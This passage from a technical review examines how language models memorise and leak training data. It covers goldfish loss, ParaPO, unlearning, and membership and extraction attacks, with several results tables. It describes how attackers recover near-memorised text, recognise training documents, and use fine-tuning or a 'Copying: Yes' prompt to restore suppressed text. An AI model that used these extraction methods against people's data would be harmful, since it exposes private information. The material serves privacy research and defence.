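Hans and colleagues also compared the meaning of the outputs with that of the originals using BERTScore, which compares a language model's internal representations of the two texts. The score was 97% after ordinary training, 75% with the goldfish loss, and 5% for a model that had not trained on the text. The goldfish model looked just like the untrained one on exact matching, but its BERTScore was much closer to that of the ordinary model. They conclude that the goldfish model might still leak paraphrases. BERTScore doesn't show which facts survived, since an output can closely resemble an article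 and still get a date wrong. But the low score without training suggests that most of the resemblance came from training on the articles.

Someone with more control over decoding can also try to fill in the missing tokens with beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at each step and extends all of them. If the right token at a masked position is only the model's third choice, greedy decoding discards it, but beam search can keep it, and the tokens after it may be probable enough for this continuation to overtake the others. Hans and colleagues tried this with 30 continuations. The model trained with $k = 3$ still resisted extraction, but with larger values of $k$, which leave fewer gaps, beam search recovered more than greedy decoding did.

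The researchers acknowledge that goldfish loss, unlike differential privacy, has no formal guarantee and can fail when near-copies of a text receive different masks. They also did not determine how well it would work on models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. One advantage over differential privacy is that many identical copies of a document do not weaken the mask, whereas every copy weakens differential privacy's guarantee.

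### Recognizing the training documents

The same researchers tested whether an attacker could tell which documents the 1.1-billion-parameter models had trained on. They used the 2,000 Wikipedia passages that appeared 50 times in training and 2,000 that never appeared. One attack scores each document by the model's loss on it. The other divides that loss by the document's size after compression with zlib, a standard program. The table gives each attack's AUC and the share of training documents it detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

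| Training | Loss: AUC | Loss: detected | Compression: AUC | Compression: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 0.4922 | 0.25% | 0.4839 | 0.10% |
| Ordinary loss | 0.9999 | 97.6% | 1.000 | 99.75% |
| Goldfish, $k = 32$ | 0.9997 | 92.2% | 1.000 | 99.35% |
| Goldfish, $k = 8$ | 0.9987 | 54.55% | 0.9997 | 95.75% |
| Goldfish, $k = 4$ | 0.9964 | 8.45% | 0.9983 | 88.5% |
| Goldfish, $k = 3$ | 0.9947 | 3.45% | 0.9963 | 69.5% |

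Both attacks did no better than chance on the model that had not seen the documents, so no other difference between the two sets reveals which documents were used in training.

The AUC barely changed at $k = 3$, although the loss attack's detection rate alone makes that setting look like a success. Both results are possible because the detection rate is measured at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which allows only two mistakes among 2,000 unused documents. If a few unused documents have a very low loss, the attacker has to set a threshold so strict that most training documents also fail to meet it.

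The documents responsible are probably repetitive ones, such as lists, which any language model predicts well. Ordinary training brings the loss on a training document close to zero, below the loss on even an easy list that wasn't in the training data, but training with the goldfish loss leaves it higher. If the loss is 0.02 on the tokens used in training and 2.5 on the quarter left out, the average is 0.64. A list that wasn't in the training data but has a loss of 0.5 then looks more like training data than the training document does.

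Dividing each loss by the text's compressed size corrects for this, because repetitive text compresses well. Suppose the list shrinks to 500 bytes and the training document to 3,000. The list then scores 0.001 and the document 0.0002, so the document again looks more like training data. The attacker's scoring has improved without any change to the model. An attacker who knew the hash function could probably do even better by leaving the masked tokens out of the score, which would bring the document's loss back down to 0.02.

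Hans and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust goldfish models to resist membership inference, because most tokens still count in the loss. But each of their documents appeared 50 times in training, and a document that appears once would be harder to detect with either goldfish or standard loss.

Tran, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning*, tested the goldfish loss on models fine-tuned on 3,000 texts, using an attack that compares the target model's loss with a reference model's. For Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia texts, the attack's AUC was 0.936 after ordinary training, 0.929 with the goldfish loss and 0.516 with differentially private training. On news articles, the goldfish loss lowered the AUC from 0.798 to 0.780 for Llama-2 7B but raised it slightly for the smaller Pythia 1.4B.

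Differential privacy made the model worse at predicting text. Perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens a model's prediction is spread across at each step, was 4.5 with differential privacy and 3.8 with both the ordinary and the goldfish loss. In a separate test on GPT-2, masking half of all tokens made the reference attack only slightly less successful and could make other attacks more successful.

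Tran and colleagues were promoting their own defence, but their results agree with those of the goldfish loss's inventors. They also suggest why masking doesn't help more. When they trained models with their own method, the models memorized some tokens without being directly trained on them, apparently through connections with other tokens.

### An invented drug in a patient's record

Membership inference concerns whole documents, whereas Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested whether models trained with the goldfish loss retain a short personal fact. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more that each ended with the name of a made-up drug, such as "Mabsartinib". Each of the 100 appeared between 1 and 64 times in the training data. After training two models on the records, they measured the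 probability each model gave each drug name, first when prompted with the start of the record and then when asked which medicine the patient had received.

General medical knowledge doesn't help anyone guess an invented name, so if a model gives the name a higher probability after training on the records, that is good evidence of information leakage.

The goldfish loss with $k = 4$ kept the models useful but ranked poorly on privacy among the methods tested. Differentially private training did better, as did using another model to replace distinctive details in the records before training. Repetition affected the goldfish loss less than ordinary training, as expected, because its mask hides the same tokens in every copy. But a drug name is only a few tokens long, and if it has four, the mask hides none of them 32% of the time.

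The ranking doesn't show how many of the names an outsider could have recovered, and the researchers trained each model with only one random seed. Still, the ranking is a more direct test of how much the goldfish loss protects patients than counting copied articles.

### Apertus

The largest models known to use the goldfish loss are probably the Apertus models, an open family from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training two versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. They set both $k$ and $h$ to 50, so the mask hid only 2% of tokens.

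In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) had arrived at the same settings in trials on smaller models. Their 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on ROUGE-L for most book passages it had seen 128 times. With the goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4.

To test Apertus for copying, the developers planted passages from public-domain books in the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. The average ROUGE-L score was about 0.18 regardless of how often a passage appeared in training, the same as for books that were not in the training data. With greedy decoding, the models often fell into repetitive loops, which can themselves lower the score. The developers repeated the test on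 the larger model with sampling, which produced more varied text, and the scores were just as low.

No version of Apertus was trained with the ordinary loss, so it is hard to say how much of this result is due to the mask. The comparison by Xu and colleagues suggests that much of it is.

Of the 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher. All came from famous texts, such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appear all over the web with different line breaks. The mask depends on the preceding 50 tokens, so one extra line break changes it for the next 50. A token that the mask hides in one copy then has a 98% chance of counting toward the loss in the other. The same would happen if several newspapers reported a person's conviction in their own words, because each report would have a different mask.

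A test on 500 tokens also reveals little about short facts. At a masking rate of 2%, a ten-token fact has an 82% chance of containing no masked tokens. If a model got such a fact right and everything else wrong, the fact would add at most 0.02 to the ROUGE-L score.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues link the goldfish loss mainly to copyright and deal with personal information separately. Before training, they replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, except in mathematical data and code. This step doesn't remove names, home addresses or mentions of illnesses.

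They also planted invented personal information and documents about fictional events so researchers could study what the models retain, but their memorization results cover only the book passages. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a membership or attribute inference test measuring how much information Apertus leaks. The model weights and planted texts are public, which would make such a test easier to run on Apertus than on most models of its size.

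### Where the prompt begins

The results of copying tests also depend on which part of a passage the tester uses as the prompt. Xu and colleagues trained models with the ordinary loss on book passages of 8,192 tokens, which filled the context window, the most text the model can read at once. When they prompted the 8-billion-parameter model with the first 50 tokens of passages it had seen 128 times, it reproduced the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of 500 passages. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt came from further into the passage, and longer prompts made up for only part of the drop. The models seem to rely on the first tokens in the window as a cue.

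A tester who starts in the wrong place can therefore miss text that a model has memorized. By contrast, recall of the passages Apertus had memorized best rose and fell with the starting point instead of falling steadily, possibly because the mask leaves different stretches exposed, so testers should try several starting points on a goldfish model too.

Xu and colleagues also used the effect as a defence. They placed 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before the part of each passage they wanted to protect, and trained new models with the ordinary loss. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results on the protected part. Lower perplexity means the model assigned the true text a higher probability.

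| Times seen in training | ROUGE-L | Perplexity on the true text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.176 | 82.2 |
| 8 | 0.179 | 12.8 |
| 64 | 0.184 | 3.7 |
| 128 | 0.181 | 3.6 |

The defence worked almost perfectly as measured by ROUGE-L. Without it, passages seen 128 times had scored 0.965. But the model still predicted protected text far better when it had seen that text more often. Each row covers different passages, which may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to account for a fall from 82 to below 4. Someone who can see the model's token probabilities could use them to recognize training passages or to rank guesses about a missing word. Xu and colleagues did not try either attack, so we don't know how well they would work here.

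## ParaPO: training a model to prefer paraphrases

The goldfish loss only works if a developer uses it before the model has learned a text, but Paraphrase Preference Optimization, or *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025), works on finished models. It looks for passages that a model has memorized, has a second model reword them, and trains the first model to prefer the reworded versions.

### The pairs and the loss

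To find text that Llama 3.1 8B had memorized, Chen and colleagues took a million web documents from the Pile. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and compared the 32 tokens it generated next with the original text. They kept the 16,000 segments with the highest ROUGE-L scores. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then rewrote each segment, with instructions to keep its length and meaning "while using different words".

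The paraphrases are meant to preserve the facts. In one pair, from a hospital's job advertisement, "Located in Nashville, Tennessee" becomes "Situated in Nashville, Tennessee", and both versions name the same medical centre. If a segment were "The patient tested positive for HIV in March", a good paraphrase would still give the diagnosis. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) also aims to prevent exact copying while preserving "semantic understanding", but it does so by changing the probabilities of selected tokens.

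ParaPO uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to teach a model which of two texts to favour. For an original segment $x$ and its paraphrase $y$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole paraphrase, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the initial model assigns to it. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the paraphrase has become, and the second does the same for the original. The constant $\beta$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, scales the difference between them. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which approaches 1 as the paraphrase becomes more probable relative to the original. DPO papers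 call the frozen copy a reference model, but unlike the reference models in membership inference, it was trained on the original text.

At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the original a million times less probable and leaves the paraphrase's probability unchanged. The loss falls to 0.22. A segment has 96 tokens, so if all of them contribute equally, each becomes only 13% less probable. If every token started with a probability of 0.99, each would still have 0.86, and the correct token would still be by far the most probable at every position. But sampling would produce the whole segment less than once in two million attempts, compared with 38% of attempts before this training. In practice, some tokens' probabilities fall more than others.

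The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so training can also lower the loss by making both texts less probable, as long as the original's probability falls further. The formula does not reward the model for losing a fact that both texts contain.

### What changed in Llama 3.1 8B

Chen and colleagues measured copying from web pages and books by prompting the model with the start of a passage and counting the outputs with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. For creative writing, they asked for stories, poems and speeches and calculated what share of the eleven-word sequences in them also occur in the Pile. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and asked the model to recite famous books and poems, which users may legitimately want it to do. All figures in the table are percentages.

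| Llama 3.1 8B | Web copying | Book copying | Creative overlap | MMLU | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 64.0 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 63.9 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO on random segments | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 63.7 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO on memorized segments | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 61.2 | 1.5 |

Book copying almost disappeared, although none of the test passages were in the ParaPO training data. Training the model on the paraphrases without penalizing the originals had little effect. Building the training pairs from random segments instead of memorized ones also had little effect on book copying. The model seems to learn a general tendency to avoid memorized text, but only when the training pairs contain such text.

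Web copying remained common, at more than one passage in five, and the model almost lost its ability to recite on request. Both effects were weaker in another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where web copying fell from 35.3% to 29.5% and quotation recall fell from 31.0% to 12.5%.

The MMLU score fell by less than three points. The model therefore kept most of the general knowledge it had acquired from its training text but lost its ability to recite that text. MMLU covers facts that appear in many documents, so it can't show whether a fact from a single person's record survives as well.

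### Long copies and short ones

In creative writing, ParaPO shortened copied passages more than it removed them. The share of eleven-word sequences found in the Pile fell from 17.3% to 14.0% in stories by Llama 3.1 8B, and from 22.3% to 13.7% in its speeches. The share of five-word sequences hardly changed, falling from 99.0% to 98.4% in stories and from 97.9% to 97.5% in speeches. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to depart from a memorized text only after reproducing a long piece of it.

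Nearly any ordinary five-word phrase occurs somewhere in the Pile, so five-word overlap is a crude measure of copying, and the figures don't show that the model still copied five-word secrets. But the measured improvement is in long sequences, and private information can be as short as a name followed by a diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring content. They applied ParaPO to Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to follow instructions, and had it write stories from prompts related to existing books. The share of stories with more than four events in common with the book fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, while the share with more than two characters in common rose from 5.9% to 6.4%. Both changes are small, and Chen and colleagues conclude that ParaPO has a limited effect on non-literal copying.

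### Copying on request

One variant of ParaPO provides evidence that the text stays in the weights. Chen and colleagues put either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before a user's conversation. The training rewarded the paraphrase as usual when the prompt said "No", and the original when it said "Yes". They also mixed in an equal amount of ordinary preference data to keep the model useful.

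Before this training, Tulu recalled 28.0% of the quotations. Afterwards it recalled 27.5% with "Yes" and 10.5% with "No". Web copying fell from 19.9% to 16.1% with "Yes" and 7.6% with "No". Without the ordinary preference data in training, web copying was 14.4% with "Yes" and 0.1% with "No", but the model followed instructions much less well.

The weights are identical in both conditions, and a request for a quotation contains only a title and an author, so the quoted text must come from the weights. A test that used only "No" would miss most of this text, which anyone who has the weights can elicit by writing "Yes".

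The evidence is weaker for plain ParaPO. The controllable variant rewarded the original wording in about half of its pairs, which may have helped preserve that wording. Plain ParaPO cut Tulu's quotation recall to 5.5% and has no line that restores it. It may have hidden the quotations or damaged them, and the recall score is consistent with either.

### Lower probabilities for memorized text

ParaPO could still reduce information leakage in one respect. Chen and colleagues calculated the model's loss on 10,000 web documents not used for ParaPO. Most were about as probable after the training as before, but many of the documents that had been most probable became noticeably less probable. Many membership inference attacks rely on finding unusually probable text, so ParaPO might make them less successful.

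How much less successful an attack becomes depends on whether training documents still score higher than unused ones. The experiment doesn't show whether they do, because it did not compare documents from the original training data with documents known to be absent from it. The goldfish loss also made training documents less probable, yet an attacker could still recognize most of them.

An attacker could also look for memorized text by comparing the probabilities a model gives an original and its paraphrase. *Hubble* (2025) planted one sentence from each of many paraphrase pairs in models' training data, and the models began to prefer the planted version after as few as four copies. ParaPO trains against this preference. If it only removed the preference, the attacker would lose a clue, but if it reversed the preference for memorized text alone, the attacker could use the reversal as a clue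 instead.

ParaPO reduced verbatim leakage, but nobody has measured its effect on information leakage. Chen and colleagues measured neither membership inference nor attribute inference. They say their data were public or came from sources without personally identifiable information, so the study could not have tracked what the model reveals about particular people. They also state that ParaPO alone "does not fully address copyright or privacy risks".

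### Unlearning: less copying, but recognizable articles

Chen and colleagues compared ParaPO with two unlearning methods, which are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make those texts less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the part of the DPO loss that penalizes the unwanted text, with no preferred alternative. Both methods also included a penalty for drifting from the original model on other text.

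The researchers applied both unlearning methods to the same books they used for the copying test. Book copying fell to 0.4% with gradient ascent and to zero with NPO, both lower than with ParaPO. Web copying fell only to about 28%, and creative overlap barely changed. Unlearning suits a developer who knows which texts to remove, while ParaPO also reduces copying of texts the developer hasn't identified.

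Unlike ParaPO, these two methods have been tested against a membership attack. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on BBC news articles and then tried to make it unlearn some of them. They also trained a copy that never saw those articles, which allows a leave-one-out comparison for the whole group. The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the articles, how well the models answered questions about them, and how easily an attack could recognize them. A membership score of 0 means the attack does no better than it does on the copy that never saw the articles. At about −100, the attack recognizes nearly all the articles because the model gives them too high a probability, and at about +100, because the model gives them too low a probability.

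| Model | Copying | Answers | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the articles | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 |
| Never saw the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty for drifting | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 |
| NPO, penalty for drifting | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 |
| NPO, further training on other articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 |

The first two unlearning methods are the ones Chen and colleagues used. NPO with a penalty for drifting removed 84% of the extra copying but only about half of the model's extra ability to answer questions, and the attack worked almost as well as before. The model in the last row copied far less than a model that never saw the articles, yet it kept about 70% of the extra ability to answer questions. It also assigned the articles such low probabilities that this revealed it had been trained on them.

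On the Harry Potter books, unlearning was better at removing content. After NPO with a penalty for drifting, the model answered questions about the books slightly worse than a model that had not trained on them, but it also lost much of its other knowledge. The membership score improved only from −57.5 to −43.5.

*EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying attack's results can vary a lot with the sample of texts, so small differences between scores mean little. By this one measure, editing the weights directly can bring membership leakage close to zero. *GROM* (2026) reports a score of −3.80 for such a method on the news articles, while NPO stayed above 100.

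ParaPO penalizes the original text much as NPO does, so membership would plausibly remain detectable. But ParaPO spreads a milder change over all memorized text instead of one collection, so membership could be easier or harder to detect than after NPO.

### Preferring something other than a paraphrase

A developer can also choose a preferred text that does not keep the meaning. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) studied computer code, where two programs can look different but do the same thing. Coding agents ran the original functions and the models' versions on the same inputs and compared the results. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions, the model's version behaved the same as the original but was written differently enough that a copying test would not flag it. Earlier versions of the models, with less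 exposure to that code, did not reproduce this behaviour.

Meeus and colleagues also used DPO to suppress 275 memorized functions in OLMo 3 32B, but they accepted a preferred version only if both its wording and its behaviour differed from the original. For about a quarter of the functions, they found no suitable rewrite and used the earlier model's output instead. The training reduced copying of both text and behaviour while keeping more than 90% of the model's usefulness, a better balance than NPO achieved. They measured the effect on the functions they had trained against, so it is unclear whether it extends to others. Small errors can also make a program fail the comparison even when most of its logic is intact.

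This is more relevant to information leakage than a count of copied words, because it checks whether the content remains when the wording changes. It is harder to apply to information about people, because while a different function may be harmless, a text that differs in content from "The patient tested positive for HIV" may be a false statement about the patient.

Another option is to reward refusals. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until it had memorized five novels, then used DPO to make it refuse to continue or retell them. The average share of a passage that it copied fell from 26.3% to 0.2%. They also rewarded correct answers to factual questions about the novels, so they meant the model to keep the facts. But it got stuck repeating itself in 58% of its answers, compared with 10% to 14% for Mistral 7B.

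### Copying that returns after fine-tuning

Further training can bring suppressed text back. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of a book's words that a model could reproduce in matching runs of at least five words. For Llama 3.1 405B, the share was as high as 92.0% before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning lowered it to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on a different author's novels raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

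The prompts described the plot but did not contain the passage, so the wording had to come from the weights. Fine-tuning several commercial models on novels had similar effects, while fine-tuning them on artificial stories restored very little. This suggests that the fine-tuning reactivated memorized text rather than only teaching the models a new task. Most of the matching text in the commercial models' outputs was in runs of five to nine words, but some runs exceeded 460 words. Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment training hides memorization instead of removing it.

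Their models had ordinary instruction tuning rather than ParaPO, but the two have similar effects on copying. Chen and colleagues found that the training that turned Llama 3.1 8B into Tulu had already cut book copying from 16.0% to 1.2% and web copying from 33.4% to 19.9%. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning also undoes ParaPO.

Studies of unlearning support the same conclusion. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless questions about other subjects can restore forgotten answers if the questions have the same form as the forgotten ones. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish memorized passages from paraphrases using small models' internal activations, without retraining the models. The classifier worked on unseen passages even after gradient ascent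 and NPO had suppressed recitation. This attack requires access to the weights. Most of the evidence on unlearning comes from a model with only 70 million parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

### Privacy tests of preference-trained models

Several studies have tested for leaks after preference training, but mostly leaks of data from later stages of training or of information in the conversation itself. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that models became more likely to reveal personal details after preference training. Users had just given the model those details and told it to keep them private, so the result doesn't measure leakage of training data.

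Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, fine-tuned a model on artificial code examples, then trained it with rewards based on human preferences. Of 319 examples the model had memorized before the reward training, 43% to 47% remained memorized afterward. Before the reward training, the model reproduced invented file paths containing people's names in 54.8% of completions. Afterward, the rate was between 12.6% and 54.8%, depending on how far the researchers let the model drift from its starting point. Preference training can therefore suppress some personal strings even when it isn't designed to, but these figures count only copies and near-copies.

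Preference data can leak too. Pappu and colleagues found that models trained directly on preferences, as in DPO, memorized 18% to 20% of one set of examples. Models memorized only 0.9% when the same examples were used just to train a separate reward model. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO overfits its preference pairs more than reward-based training does, which makes the pairs easier to identify as training data. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested whether an attack could tell which pairs a DPO model had been trained on. Even differentially private fine-tuning did not protect the pairs sufficiently, but replacing them with private synthetic pairs reduced the attack's success to close to chance.

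ParaPO builds its pairs from the segments that the model has memorized best. If those segments were patient notes, the developer would be training the model on each note again, along with a paraphrase that states the same diagnosis.

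## Membership inference and partly memorized text

A model can appear not to copy its training data because greedy decoding gets a single token wrong. Training that makes memorized text slightly less probable, as ParaPO does, can turn exact copies into such near misses. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measured how close these near misses are to exact copies.

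### Counting wrong first choices

Chen and Shokri split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix of $n$ tokens. At each position in the suffix, they give the model the true text up to that point and check whether its most probable next token matches the passage. They call the number of mismatches $k$. If $k$ is zero, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly.

In their example, the training data contain the sentence "Alice's ID is 123 456 789", and each digit is one token. Prompted with "Alice's ID is", the model outputs nine zeros. If someone changes the first digit to 1, the model continues with 23 456 666. If they then change the seventh digit to 7, it finishes with 89. Two corrections are enough, so $k$ is 2, although the first output had no digit in common with the real number. Neither an exact-match test nor ROUGE-L would detect a leak. A thief who knew that two corrections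 were enough, but not where to make them, would have 2,916 numbers to try (36 pairs of positions, with nine other digits at each position) instead of a billion.

The researchers applied this count to Pythia 6.9B, using the last ten tokens of 7,000 training passages from seven parts of the Pile. On average, $k$ was 0 for 10.5% of the passages and 1 or 2 for another 18.7%. The most common values were 4 and 5, each for about 16% of the passages. Chen and Shokri describe every passage with at least one wrong token, 89.5% of the total, as partly memorized.

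That description goes too far, because they counted $k$ only for text the model had trained on. Any good language model also predicts many tokens correctly in text it has never seen. It can predict "America" after "the United States of" without having memorized the passage. A model may get five of a suffix's ten tokens right just from common patterns in English, and we can't tell how many of the 89.5% involve memorization without the same count for unseen passages. The same problem affects their finding that $k$ falls as models get larger, since larger models also predict unseen text better.

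The passages with only one or two wrong tokens are more worrying, because someone might be able to correct them. Chen and Shokri tried this by comparing the model with a much smaller one from the same family, which had presumably memorized less. At each step they favoured tokens to which the larger model assigned a higher probability than the smaller model's predictions would suggest. On average across the seven sources, this recovered about 9% of the suffixes with one wrong token and 0.2% of those with two. Greedy decoding, by definition, recovers none of these. Such suffixes are a minority, so the gain was less than 1% of all the passages tested. The method also failed on some suffixes that greedy decoding gets right, because the comparison sometimes replaced a correct token.

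The attack therefore proves that recovery is possible, but not that it is easy. The main experiments used suffixes of only ten tokens, although suffixes of 20 and 50 tokens with one wrong token were about as easy to recover. No successful recovery required more than two corrections. The attacker also needs the passage's true beginning, which was over 100 tokens long in most of these tests, and the model's token probabilities, which a provider can withhold by returning only text.

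Chen and Shokri suggest that developers could protect chosen passages by editing a model to raise those passages' $k$, but they didn't test this or apply their count to models with anti-copying training. The count would be useful in studies of such training because a method that raises $k$ from 0 to 1 and one that raises it to 8 can score equally well on an exact-match test, though the first leaves the text much easier to recover.

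### Memory assembled from near-copies

A model can also build up its memory of a text from several versions of it. News stories, licences and legal notices appear on the web in many slightly different forms. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested how much each form adds to a model's memory of the others. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens and inserted ten versions of each into a public-domain book, leaving one version unchanged and replacing some tokens in the other nine. They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books, then used membership inference to distinguish the original sequences from 100 similar ones that were not in the books.

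| Versions hidden in the book | AUC for recognizing the original |
|---|---|
| The original, once | 0.59 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original, ten times | 0.90 |

Nine near-copies, each with four changes, strengthened the model's memory of the original almost as much as nine exact copies. Even versions with a third of their tokens replaced strengthened it somewhat.

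This weakens the common precaution of removing repeated text before training, which developers often take because models memorize such text most readily. Many of their programs delete only exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, so four well-spaced replacements in a 100-token sequence are enough to prevent its deletion. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in the Pile also have at least one near-copy that differs by no more than four tokens. For example, when newspapers print lightly edited versions of one agency report about a person's conviction, removing exact duplicates may leave most of the repetition in place.

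### Recognizing text that a model saw once

A model may memorize a passage too weakly to complete it, but strongly enough for an attacker to tell that it was in the training data. The attacks on goldfish-trained models succeeded at this, but each target document had appeared 50 times in training. A large model sees most of its pretraining data, the text it is first trained on, only once or a few times.

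Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five membership inference attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They took training documents from the Pile's training set and unused documents from its test set, so the two groups should differ only in whether the models were trained on them. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every attack and every type of text except code, where it reached about 0.7. Most results were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

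Part of the explanation is that, in pretraining, one document among many millions has little influence on the weights, especially if it is used only once. When Duan and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on the same models at successive stages of training, success generally rose early on and then declined as the models were trained on more data. In a separate family of models, success increased with the number of passes over the training set.

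Used and unused texts are also hard to tell apart because they share wording. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unused Wikipedia article also occurred somewhere in the training set, as did 41% of those in an unused biomedical paper. A model may therefore assign high probability to an unused article because much of its wording appeared elsewhere in the training data. An attack also has to correct for how predictable a text is. Comparison with a reference model worked best overall. Ideally, the reference model is trained on similar but separate data, but separately collected web data sets overlap so much that a suitable reference model is hard to find.

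### Test sets that gave the answer away

Some earlier studies had reported much better results, with AUCs of around 0.8. Many had no list of documents from the same source that were left out of training, so they used dates to choose them. In the WikiMIA test set, the training documents are Wikipedia articles about events before the model's training data ended, and the unused documents are articles about later events. An attack can separate the two groups by the years, people and events they mention, even if the model has memorized nothing.

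Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, demonstrated the flaw with a classifier that counts the words in each document and never queries the language model. It reached an AUC of 0.97 on WikiMIA. Its AUC was 0.65 on documents from the Pile's own training and test sets, so wording offers some clues even in this fairer comparison. Statistics based on text sampled from the model added no significant information to the word counts. Maricato also cites earlier work in which a popular attack scored about 0.7 on WikiMIA and about 0.5 on Wikipedia articles from the Pile's own split.

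These results remove the evidence for many apparent leaks, but they don't prove that pretrained models leak nothing, because the attacks might have been too weak.

### Strong attacks on pretrained models

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of web pages, so every page was in the training data of about half the models. To attack one model, they compared its loss on a page with the losses of 128 others, some trained with the page and some without it, and checked which group's losses its own loss resembled more. This comes close to a leave-one-out comparison for every page at once.

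With a single pass over the training data, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across model sizes, but it didn't rise steadily with size. A model with 85 million parameters had the highest AUC, and the largest model was among the hardest to attack. Repetition mattered more than size: a model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data.

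Pretrained models do leak membership, but on average only modestly. No ordinary attacker could carry out this procedure, so the figures are a practical upper limit for weaker attacks on the same models, though not a mathematical guarantee like that of differential privacy. The figures are harder to apply to the models people use now, which are far larger and train on much more text relative to their size. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, for example, trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, against 20 in these experiments. In the tests by Duan and colleagues, larger models were slightly easier to attack and more training data made attacks harder, so the two differences may have opposite effects.

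Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the examples that are easiest to extract are the easiest to recognize as training data, and found no correlation. One possible reason is that the two tests measure different things. For example, a model can reproduce a prayer that appears on hundreds of websites, even though no single copy has a detectable effect on the model. An odd forum post may have a detectable effect even if the model can't come close to reproducing it. This finding is among the most direct evidence that a developer who suppresses the passages that are easiest to extract may leave the most recognizable ones untouched.

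Individual documents can also be badly exposed even when the average is modest. Maricato prompted Pythia 6.9B with the text before an email address or telephone number in each of 500 training documents. For 83 of them, at least one of 32 samples contained the exact address or number, and the model did not produce it when prompted with the beginning of a different document. This control rules out addresses that the model outputs whatever the prompt. But the model could still have guessed an address from a name and an employer mentioned just before it, so some of the 83 may not be memorized.

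Weak evidence about single passages can also add up. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri et al., 2024) argues that existing attacks do work on language models when the attacker tests many documents together. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on single paragraphs. If the scores follow a bell curve and each paragraph provides independent evidence, averaging the scores of 100 paragraphs raises the AUC to about 0.90. Real paragraphs by one author are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. But someone who has posted on a medical forum for years may have written far more than 100 paragraphs, and a developer's use of that forum's posts could itself be revealing.

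### Fine-tuned models

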